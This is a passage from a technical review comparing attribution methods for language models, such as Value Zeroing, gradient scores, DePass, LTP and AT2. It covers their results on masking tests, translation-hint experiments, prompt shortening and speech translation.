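| Average | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With the original probabilities, method A would keep one word on average and method B would keep 2.4. With the new probabilities, both keep 1.6. Huang and Chan search for α numerically, repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%, and use the area under the resulting curve as the final measure.

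This removes the unfair difference in the number of words, but the sizes of the scores still matter. Suppose a method gives one word 0.99, a few words 0.02 and all others 0.01. To keep half of the words, α must be about 0.15. The probability of keeping a word is then 0.56 for a score of 0.02 and 0.50 for a score of 0.01, so the choice between these words is almost random. A test that removes words in order would remove every word with 0.02 before any word with 0.01. Two methods with the same ranking can therefore get different results under soft masking, even after the correction.

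### Corrected results

No method was consistently best on corrected sufficiency. On corrected comprehensiveness, Value Zeroing averaged 0.766 across five datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.779 for random scores. On Mistral-7B, it averaged 0.516, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, and the other three contain yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about short stories, and biographies to continue.

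Huang and Chan also tested the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with these average results.

| Score | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient×input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

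All the methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, but the differences between them are small and the best method varies by dataset. Integrated Gradients did best on both sets of film reviews, the plain gradient on both sets of questions, and attention weights on the biographies.

Comprehensiveness is less informative. Value Zeroing performs about as well as random scores, and three of the four gradient scores perform slightly worse. Huang and Chan argue that their measures don't simply reward methods that spread their scores over many words, because random scores do this most evenly and still perform poorly. Random scores do perform poorly on sufficiency, but they don't perform poorly on comprehensiveness for any of the three models.

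Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness should also be treated with some caution. The method multiplies each value vector by the gradient of the output and weights the result by the similarity of query and key. Using rescaled similarities instead of the usual attention weights spreads the scores over more words. In the main experiments, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that gave the best results on each dataset and model, using the same measures they report, while nearly all the other methods kept their default settings.

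The results for Value Zeroing also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the first version, its average comprehensiveness on Mistral was 0.249, less than half the 0.548 for random scores. The revision raised the number of random maskings per text from 3 to 15, but this alone is unlikely to explain the change, because averages over thousands of texts should already have been fairly stable. Other details of the procedure probably matter as much as the choice of score.

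### Removing words in order of score

Huang and Chan also removed words outright, 5% at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They recorded how often the model's answer changed at each step and calculated the area under the resulting curve. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher values are better.

| Score | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
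| Attention weights, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| Gradient×input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

Value Zeroing is best on both sets of film reviews, where two of the gradient scores are slightly worse than random. On BoolQ, all four gradient scores do much better than Value Zeroing. The opposite test, which starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scoring words first, gives the same pattern. The results for Mistral are similar, except that attention weights do better than Value Zeroing on all three datasets.

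An average over the datasets hides this reversal. The reversal may occur because a yes/no answer depends on how the question relates to the passage. Information from the relevant words may first reach the question's tokens and then pass from there to the final position. Value Zeroing would miss part of this indirect route, but a gradient of the answer includes it. In a film review, many words support the answer by themselves, so it may be enough to find the words that most affect the final representation.

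The strong results on film reviews also suggest that Value Zeroing does poorly under soft masking partly because of the sizes of its scores, not their order. The scores are low on average, and raising them all to a small power makes most of the probabilities nearly equal.

Value Zeroing as originally defined doesn't measure how zeroing a token affects the prediction. Huang and Chan suggest that it does so directly, and that it should therefore in theory be the upper limit for deletion tests that measure changes in probability. But even a direct measure of single-word effects would miss words that matter only in combination.

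Value Zeroing also took 45.2 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.5 for Integrated Gradients and 0.6 for gradient×input.

### Recomputed and fixed attention

In the tests so far, the model recomputed its attention weights for every masked text, which Huang and Chan call dynamic routing. With fixed routing, they run the model on the original text, store all the attention weights, and make the model reuse them when words are masked. Masking a word then mostly removes its content without redirecting attention elsewhere.

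Fixed routing should also reduce a side effect of masking with zeros. In Llama and Mistral, a zero word vector has a zero key in the first layer, so its dot product with any query is zero. The softmax still gives the position some weight, because the exponential of zero is one. The masked position's query is also zero, so it attends equally to itself and all earlier positions and receives the average of their values, which the next normalisation scales up. With recomputed attention, masking even an unimportant word therefore adds a meaningless vector that later positions can attend to. This may be one reason why random scores do so well on comprehensiveness.

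Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged within each layer, so it should benefit from a test that does the same. The table gives the average corrected comprehensiveness.

| Model | Attention | Value Zeroing | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recomputed | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 0.532 | 0.466 |
| Mistral-7B | Recomputed | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 0.609 | 0.602 |

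On Llama, Value Zeroing does benefit, going from slightly below random scores to clearly above them. It has the best average of all the methods, ahead of DeepLIFT with 0.526. BoolQ is again an exception, with 0.576 for Value Zeroing and 0.691 for random scores. On Mistral, the averages show no improvement relative to random scores, and Value Zeroing ranks in the middle of the methods.

The Mistral average, however, depends heavily on one unusual dataset, SST-2, where random scores reached 1.031 and Value Zeroing only 0.719. Without SST-2, Value Zeroing averages 0.582, compared with 0.495 for random scores, and is about level with the plain gradient (0.582), gradient×input (0.581) and attention weights (0.584). Value Zeroing therefore does better than the published average suggests, but this isn't evidence that holding attention fixed caused the improvement. Such evidence would require results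 on the same four datasets with recomputed attention.

Gradient methods do slightly better on sufficiency when attention is fixed. DeepLIFT ranks first on Llama with 0.584, compared with 0.574 for Value Zeroing, and the plain gradient ranks first on Mistral with 0.553, compared with 0.533 for Value Zeroing. Fixed attention therefore doesn't favour interventions in general, even though it matches an assumption of Value Zeroing.

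### DePass and Layer-wise Target Propagation

Two newer methods follow the contribution of each word through the whole model. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carry each input token's part of every vector forwards, as DecompX does, but treat the feed-forward network differently. If q_j is the part of a neuron's input that comes from token j, the token's share of the neuron's output is

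exp(q_j) / Σ_k exp(q_k)

Suppose "pictures" contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and "Martha" contributes −1, so the output is 2. DecompX assigns them 3 and −1. DePass assigns them 1.96 and 0.04, so "Martha" gets a little credit even though it reduced the output. DePass can also dilute a token's share. If one token contributes 3 and a hundred others contribute nothing, that token receives only 17% of the output.

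Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13b-chat with factual prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and with sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. Removing the words that DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer substantially more than removing those ranked highest by gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, attention weights or rollout. When only the top-ranked words remained, the methods gave similar results. The study measured absolute change, so a rise in the probability of the correct answer counts as much as a fall.

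Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) instead work backwards from the answer in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method, LTP, starts with the learned vector that turns the model's final representation into the correct answer's logit. It carries this vector back through each layer, then scores each word by taking the dot product of the result with the word's original vector. Where attention multiplies several quantities, LTP gives half of the weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths. It also divides the weight equally between the two branches that Llama's feed-forward network multiplies.

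With these settings, LTP's rules closely resemble those of AttnLRP, which was the best score for Llama on agreement sentences. LTP also uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. The main comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it can't show whether LTP improves on it.

Jantsch and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and short film reviews (IMDb). They measured the probability of the correct answer after replacing the top-ranked words with zeros, and again after replacing all the other words. The table gives the second result minus the first, both as areas under a curve, so higher values are better.

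| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
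| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP ranks first on every dataset, and its lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the fact that LTP counts how words affect attention as well as the content that attention moves. They tested this on Known 1000 by varying the weight given to each. Giving content 50–70% of the weight worked best, so ignoring the effects on attention, as DePass does, loses useful information.

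DePass does worse than both kinds of attention weights on all three datasets, although Hong and colleagues found the opposite on factual prompts. Either the model or the kind of masking could explain the disagreement. Hong and colleagues used an older Llama model and joined the remaining words into a shorter prompt, while Jantsch and colleagues replaced the removed words with zeros. Each group also found that its own method was best. The dilution of shares probably doesn't explain why DePass fails on film reviews, because these had at most 500 characters and DePass did fairly well on SQuAD's paragraphs.

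Attention weights do surprisingly well given the earlier objections to them, perhaps partly because of which words were masked. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens on Known 1000 and masked only words in the paragraph or review on the other datasets. Attention weights often overrate markers such as the one at the start of a text, but this test doesn't penalise them for it. Rollout uses the same weights but does far worse than their mean, perhaps because it is biased towards the first words of a text.

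Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) is the method in the table most similar to the norm-based scores. Like ALTI, it measures how close each contribution is to the resulting vector. It does worse than random scores on two of the three datasets. One likely disadvantage is that it follows the representation regardless of which answer the test measures. ALTI-Logit, which explains a particular answer, did much better than simple gradients on agreement sentences with Llama, so the poor results may not apply to it.

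### Predicting the effects of attention knockout

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, provide the closest comparison of other scores with attention knockout. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each attention head:

c_j = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · A_j^lh

Here A_j^lh is the attention that head h in layer l gives to token j, averaged over the generated words, and θ_lh is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they removed each source (such as a word or sentence) with probability one half and measured the effect on the model's response. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 texts, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

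Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head. This applies attention knockout to the whole model, so it also blocks the indirect routes that remain when knockout covers only a few layers. It also avoids the problem with zero vectors, because the softmax gives the blocked positions no weight.

One study compared AT2 with mean attention weights and the gradient norm on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about documents. For a third model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the study also scored the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. One measure was the fall in the log-probability of the response after blocking the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between the actual effects of blocking many random sets of sources and the effects predicted by adding up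 the scores.

AT2 consistently beat mean attention and the gradient norm. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many knockouts of each text. On Phi-3.5-mini, mean attention did quite poorly but AT2 still did well, so much of the problem there was weighting all heads equally. AT2's coefficients also worked about as well on new tasks as on the tasks they came from.

This is good evidence that attention weights can predict knockout effects if each head has a suitable coefficient. It is weaker evidence against gradients, because AT2 was trained on the same kind of intervention that the test uses, while the gradient norm received no training. The gradient norm was also barely better than random on Llama's agreement sentences, so it is a poor representative of methods such as AttnLRP and LTP.

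Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test Attn-norm, GlobEnc, ALTI or Value Zeroing, and neither did the studies of DePass and LTP. Huang and Chan did not use knockout as a reference. None of these results can therefore show how well norm-based scores predict the effects of knockout. AT2 only partly fills this gap. Its coefficients can adjust for a head whose value vectors are generally long, but they can't distinguish between two tokens that receive the same attention in that head and have value vectors of different lengths.

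### Agreement with interventions inside the model

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with ablation in two more recent models, Gemma-4-E4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers asked the models to judge whether a story's author was in the wrong. Some prompts also included the user's opinion that the author was. The researchers trained a small network to add a vector, called an edit, at every position after a middle layer. The edits were meant to make the model's predictions under one prompt resemble those under the other, with the written response unchanged.

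Integrated Gradients was used to score each edit's contribution, starting from a baseline with no edits. Edits were then removed one at a time, and the later layers were recalculated. For each text, the scores were compared with the effects of removal at ten positions.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

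The table gives the median rank correlation with the effect of ablation. The values for Integrated Gradients are much higher than its correlations with blank-out in BERT, but the tests differ in important ways. Im and colleagues scored edits instead of input words, and "no edit" is a natural baseline. Of the ten positions, five had the largest Integrated Gradients scores and five were chosen at random. This selection leaves out most of the unimportant positions, whose order is mostly noise. It also favours Integrated Gradients over the length of the edit, because it guarantees a wide range of Integrated Gradients scores but not of edit lengths.

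Results for LTP show how much unimportant items can lower the rank correlation between two methods. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP scores for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with results from activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output for a different input. Pearson's correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. About 900 heads had hardly any effect, and among the rest the rank correlation was 0.905.

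Im and colleagues also found large scores at positions that seem meaningless to a reader. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space tokens scored in the top 5% of positions in their text. They checked this without the trained edits, by exchanging the model's own vectors between the two prompts. Exchanging the vectors at whitespace tokens alone removed 11.4% of the difference between Gemma's predictions under the two prompts. Adding the positions of the final question raised this to 16.2%. Across these tests and similar ones on the DeepSeek model, the effects were about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as when the same number of random positions were exchanged.

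## Whether the choice of score changes a practical result

People who use attribution scores at work rarely look at the whole ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 cared most about which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. The sign of these features mattered to 19, and their order to 18. All but one thought that raw values from different methods could not be compared, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

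A correlation over the full ranking of words therefore depends largely on the order of unimportant words, which most of these users would never notice. A different top word, or a different sign for the same top word, is more likely to matter.

### Overlap of the top words

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviews into several measures. The simplest is the overlap between the top k words of two scores, a and b:

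overlap = |top_k(a) ∩ top_k(b)| / k

A stricter version counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both lists, and other versions also require the same sign.

Overlap does not always separate serious disagreements from trivial ones. In the earlier rank correlation example with three invented scores, A and B both rank "pictures" first but differ in second place, while C swaps A's top two words, "pictures" and "Martha".

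| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ over five words | 0 | 0.9 |
| Overlap of the top two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top two, same rank required | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overlap of the top one | 1 | 0 |

A and C have perfect top-two overlap, although they rank different nouns first. Comparing only the top word is better for a sentence with one cue word, while a larger k makes more sense for a film review with many relevant words.

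The stricter measure can also make scores look too different. If one list of 11 words has an extra word at the top and otherwise follows the other list, the two share ten words but none has the same rank, so the overlap is 0.91 and the stricter measure is 0. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of each text, for a recurrent network that sorted AG News texts by topic. The stricter measure was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But gradient×input and the plain gradient agreed on many of the important words, though not on their exact order. Their plain overlap reached 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for two random lists.

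Sign agreement is undefined for unsigned scores such as Value Zeroing, GlobEnc and ALTI. Two people could both find "Martha" ranked highest and draw opposite conclusions about whether it helped the model.

When methods disagree, users seem to have no good way of choosing between them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Participants chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 66.7% of the time it appeared, and gradient×input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, which may be sensible grounds for trusting the method in general but are not evidence about a particular prediction.

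### Attribution maps as hints for a translation model

Using the scores in a practical task is one way to find out how much the choice of score matters. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, extracted attribution maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave them to an untrained model, the student. Each map contains a score for every pair of a source word and a word in the translation. The researchers reasoned that a map should help the student more if it captures how the teacher uses the source.

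The teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The students had the same overall design as Marian-MT and learned from 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three source languages, with English as the target. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescaled each map to values between 0 and 1, then combined it with the student's attention scores before the softmax. They tried adding, averaging and multiplying the two, and replacing the attention scores with the map.

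Multiplication in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence, worked best. The table gives the results as BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Map | Marian-MT, German | Marian-MT, French | Marian-MT, Arabic | mBART, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 |
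| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Gradient×input, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Gradient×input, first layer | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 |
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 |

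The choice of score makes a large difference here. With Marian-MT as the teacher, Value Zeroing and attention weights add 20 to 29 points. Four of the five gradient scores from the first layer add 8 to 13, and the fifth, GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines, adds less. Part of the gap comes from the choice of layer. Gradient×input gains 3 to 5 points when taken from the last encoder layer instead of the first, while the Value Zeroing and attention maps are averages over all layers.

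Value Zeroing and attention weights are about equally useful for Marian-MT but not for mBART. For mBART, they disagree about the top source word, and this determines whether the map helps at all. mBART's attention map gives high values to the last source token for every word of the translation. Adding this map to the student model's attention scores gave only 25.0 BLEU for German, slightly less than using no map, while adding the Value Zeroing map gave 43.4.

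These gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the correct translation and gave it to the student at test time too. They acknowledge this and treat the BLEU scores as relative measures, not as ordinary test results. Each map contains information about the answer, such as how many tokens the translation has and which source words each token depends on.

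One example shows the effect. The German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student produced "I thought it was finished", a good translation that scores only 9.9. With the Value Zeroing map, it produced "I thought this might be the end of it", which scores 58.1. The map helped the student predict the wording of the reference, which is not the same as representing the meaning of the source more accurately.

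In control experiments, random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, and maps with high values near the diagonal lowered it by 3 to 4, so the student needs information specific to the sentence. But neither control contains a real alignment between the two sentences. A map from a word-alignment program that never used the teacher would be a better test. If it helped as much as Value Zeroing, the experiment would be measuring alignment rather than how the teacher works.

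A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues had the student reproduce the teacher's own output instead of the human translations. The ranking was almost the same. For German, attention weights reached 75.4 BLEU and Value Zeroing 74.2, compared with 66.3 to 67.3 for most of the gradient scores and 54.6 without a map. The main objection still applies, because the student received a map computed from the answer.

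The ranking also depends on where the map is applied. Cross-attention is the natural place for a map from source words to translated words, because it connects the translation to the source, whereas encoder attention connects source words with each other. Yet most maps made the student worse when applied to cross-attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that a fixed map becomes misleading once the student's wording departs from the reference. With multiplication, Integrated Gradients raised French from 27.0 to 31.7, while Value Zeroing lowered it to 26.3 and attention weights to 19.9. A researcher who had tried only cross-attention would therefore have recommended a gradient score for French.

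The translation study's ranking of the methods in the encoder resembles the ranking from masking tests on Llama and Mistral when researchers removed words from film reviews in order of score. The resemblance does not hold for yes/no questions or under soft masking, so the translation study does not establish a general order of the methods.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence that the top few words matter most. They trained another transformer to predict each method's map from the source and its translation, then compared the quality of the predictions with the BLEU score a student model achieved using that method's maps. The overlap between the predicted and actual top three source words had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with BLEU, depending on the language and on how the student used the map. For KL divergence, which compares all the scores for a word, the correlation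 was only 0.27 to 0.56. It was also positive, even though a higher divergence means a worse prediction. Value Zeroing had a high divergence but was among the most useful methods.

Each correlation comes from only eight points, one per method. Even if the methods were independent, the 95% interval for 0.88 would be about 0.46 to 0.98. The overlap also measures how easily a transformer can imitate a method's maps, not how well two methods agree. Still, the result fits what the data scientists said about relying on the top features.

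### Shortening prompts

*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution scores to shorten prompts and so reduce the cost of running large models. A small BERT-style model scores the words with GlobEnc or DecompX. The program then sends the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% of the words, in their original order, to a larger model. Raiyan and colleagues tested five larger models, including Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets.

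The table gives the share of correct answers when the model received half of each prompt. The results for film reviews and maths problems come from o3-mini, and those for questions about everyday situations come from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Raiyan and colleagues ran the random selection twice, once alongside each score.

| Words kept | Film reviews | Everyday questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
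| All | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.961 |
| Top half, GlobEnc | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.332 |
| Top half, DecompX | 0.641 | 0.774 | 0.533 |
| Random half, two runs | 0.886 and 0.893 | 0.713 and 0.734 | 0.058 and 0.011 |
| Bottom half, GlobEnc | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.014 |
| Bottom half, DecompX | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.014 |

GlobEnc is better than DecompX by 0.29 on film reviews but worse by 0.20 on maths. The two random runs differ by at most 0.05, so noise is unlikely to explain either result. With the other models too, GlobEnc did better on film reviews and everyday questions in nearly every setting, and DecompX always did better on maths.

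For film reviews, the method is usable with GlobEnc but not with DecompX. GlobEnc loses only 2.5 percentage points with half of the words kept, while DecompX does much worse than random selection. For maths, the choice matters less because neither score preserves enough of the problem. Even with 80% of the words kept, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 0.724 with GlobEnc and 0.850 with DecompX. LLMLingua-2, a model trained to compress prompts, reached 0.920, so it would be a better choice than either attribution score.

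The film-review result is surprising because DecompX had outperformed GlobEnc when DecompX's developers masked words in BERT itself. Stranger still, the words DecompX ranked lowest were more useful to o3-mini than the words DecompX ranked highest, and a random mixture was more useful than either.

This could be because DecompX scores are signed and GlobEnc scores are not. Suppose the program ranked the words in every review, including the negative ones, by their support for "positive". The top half would contain "wonderful" but not "boring", so negative reviews would look positive. The bottom half would make positive reviews look negative, and a random half would keep some words of both kinds. GlobEnc could rank "wonderful" and "boring" equally high.

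The published F1 scores give this explanation some support. With 60% of the words chosen by DecompX, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 0.724 and an F1 score of 0.704. If half of the reviews were positive and the F1 score is an average over the two classes, GPT-3.5 must have classified about 98% of one class correctly and 47% of the other. We would expect this gap if the shortened reviews all leaned towards the same sentiment.

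Llama-3 8B's result fits less well. With the half of the words that DecompX ranked highest, it reached 0.868, far above o3-mini's 0.641, and did not appear to favour one class. If both models received the same shortened reviews, those reviews must have kept much of the information. Ranking the words by the absolute size of their DecompX scores would show how much of the problem comes from the scores' signs.

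Signs also matter for the mathematical argument behind the method. Let f(D) be the increase in a model's loss after deleting a set D of q words, and let s_j be the score of word j. Raiyan and colleagues prove that

f(D) ≤ C · Σ_{j in D} s_j + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

where C and γ are constants for the task. Deleting the lowest-scoring words makes the first term as small as possible. The second term covers harm that comes from deleting words together, and it grows roughly with the square of their number. Raiyan and colleagues use it to explain why maths problems, where every number may depend on the others, suffer so much.

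The proof assumes that deleting one word never does more harm than C times its score. The program rescales the DecompX scores to make the lowest in each sentence zero, so the assumption implies that deleting the lowest-scoring word alone does no harm. This is hard to accept if that word is the strongest evidence against the class, as "boring" could be in a negative review.

Raiyan and colleagues note that they did not check whether scores from a small encoder predict the effects of deletion in a much larger model. Their results therefore don't show that GlobEnc describes BERT more faithfully than DecompX does. They also warn that the larger models may have seen these public datasets in training, which could raise the results for all the shortened prompts, including the random ones.

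### Which of several cues a model uses

The choice of score can also change what researchers believe about a model. Amirzadeh and colleagues used Value Zeroing and concluded that BERT relies mostly on the first of several gender cues and GPT-2 on the later ones. They would have missed this pattern if they had used only attention weights.

Value patching supported the claim except for GPT-2 with only two cues. In that case, Value Zeroing ranked the surname first, but the first name had the larger effect on the prediction. This disagreement could matter in practice because Amirzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers might save computation by leaving out redundant cues. A developer who followed the Value Zeroing scores would keep the surname and drop the more informative first name. The risk is smaller with more cues, since a later "he" or "actor" is informative by itself.

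The claim also covers only texts where the model predicted the right pronoun. BERT did so in 97.8% of the test texts after fine-tuning, but GPT-2 did so in only 77.9%. The results therefore leave out 22.1% of the test texts for GPT-2, and it may have used its cues differently in those.

Value patching changes the model's internal vectors, so a test on ordinary text would also be useful. Researchers could reverse the gender of one cue, leave the others alone and record which pronoun the model assigns the higher probability. If BERT relies mainly on the first cue, changing that cue should affect the prediction more than changing any other. Unlike value patching, this test would also let the attention weights change.

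### Speech or transcript

Some speech-translation models transcribe a recording and then translate it with access to both the recording and the transcript. In principle, such a model can use the recording to correct mistakes in the transcript or account for the speaker's emphasis. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model does this when translating from English into six other languages.

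They added up the Value Zeroing scores for the recording, the transcript and the words already translated. The recording's share was 2.3%, averaged over the layers. They also trained two other versions of the model. One learned mostly from examples without a transcript, which raised the recording's share to 3.5%. The other learned from examples where a quarter of the transcripts contained errors, and the recording's share was 5.1%.

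A small share is not conclusive by itself, for two reasons. First, the recording has 25 tokens per second, so one word may cover around ten tokens. Neighbouring tokens may therefore be redundant, which would lower all their scores. Second, the model could have taken information from the recording while writing the transcript, and Value Zeroing would attribute this information to the transcript.

Romero-Díaz and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour. They replaced part of the transcript with unrelated words, so that "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick", and left the recording unchanged. As they replaced more words, the original model's translations got worse at almost the same rate whether or not it had access to the recording during translation. If the model had been using much information from the recording by some route that Value Zeroing missed,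 access to the recording should have helped. This is good evidence that the original model relies mainly on the transcript.

The version trained on faulty transcripts was much more robust, as its higher share would suggest. Its translations got only slightly worse even when 30% of the words in the transcript were wrong. But someone who saw only the 5.1% would probably have concluded that this model hardly used the recording either. Value Zeroing ranked the three versions correctly by robustness but did not show how large the differences were. Running it separately on correct and faulty transcripts would show whether the recording's share rises when the transcript has errors.

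A third test used pairs of recordings that have the same words but need different translations because the emphasis differs. It measures roughly the percentage of pairs where both translations fit the emphasis better than the alternative does. Here are the averages for German and Spanish.

| Training | Recording's share | With the recording | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3% | 16.6 | 15.3 |
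| Mostly without transcripts | 3.5% | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| With faulty transcripts | 5.1% | 17.7 | 15.4 |

The version trained on faulty transcripts again did best, although all the results are low. The version trained mostly without transcripts did no better than the original, even though its Value Zeroing share for the recording was about one and a half times as large. A higher share therefore did not guarantee better use of the speaker's emphasis.
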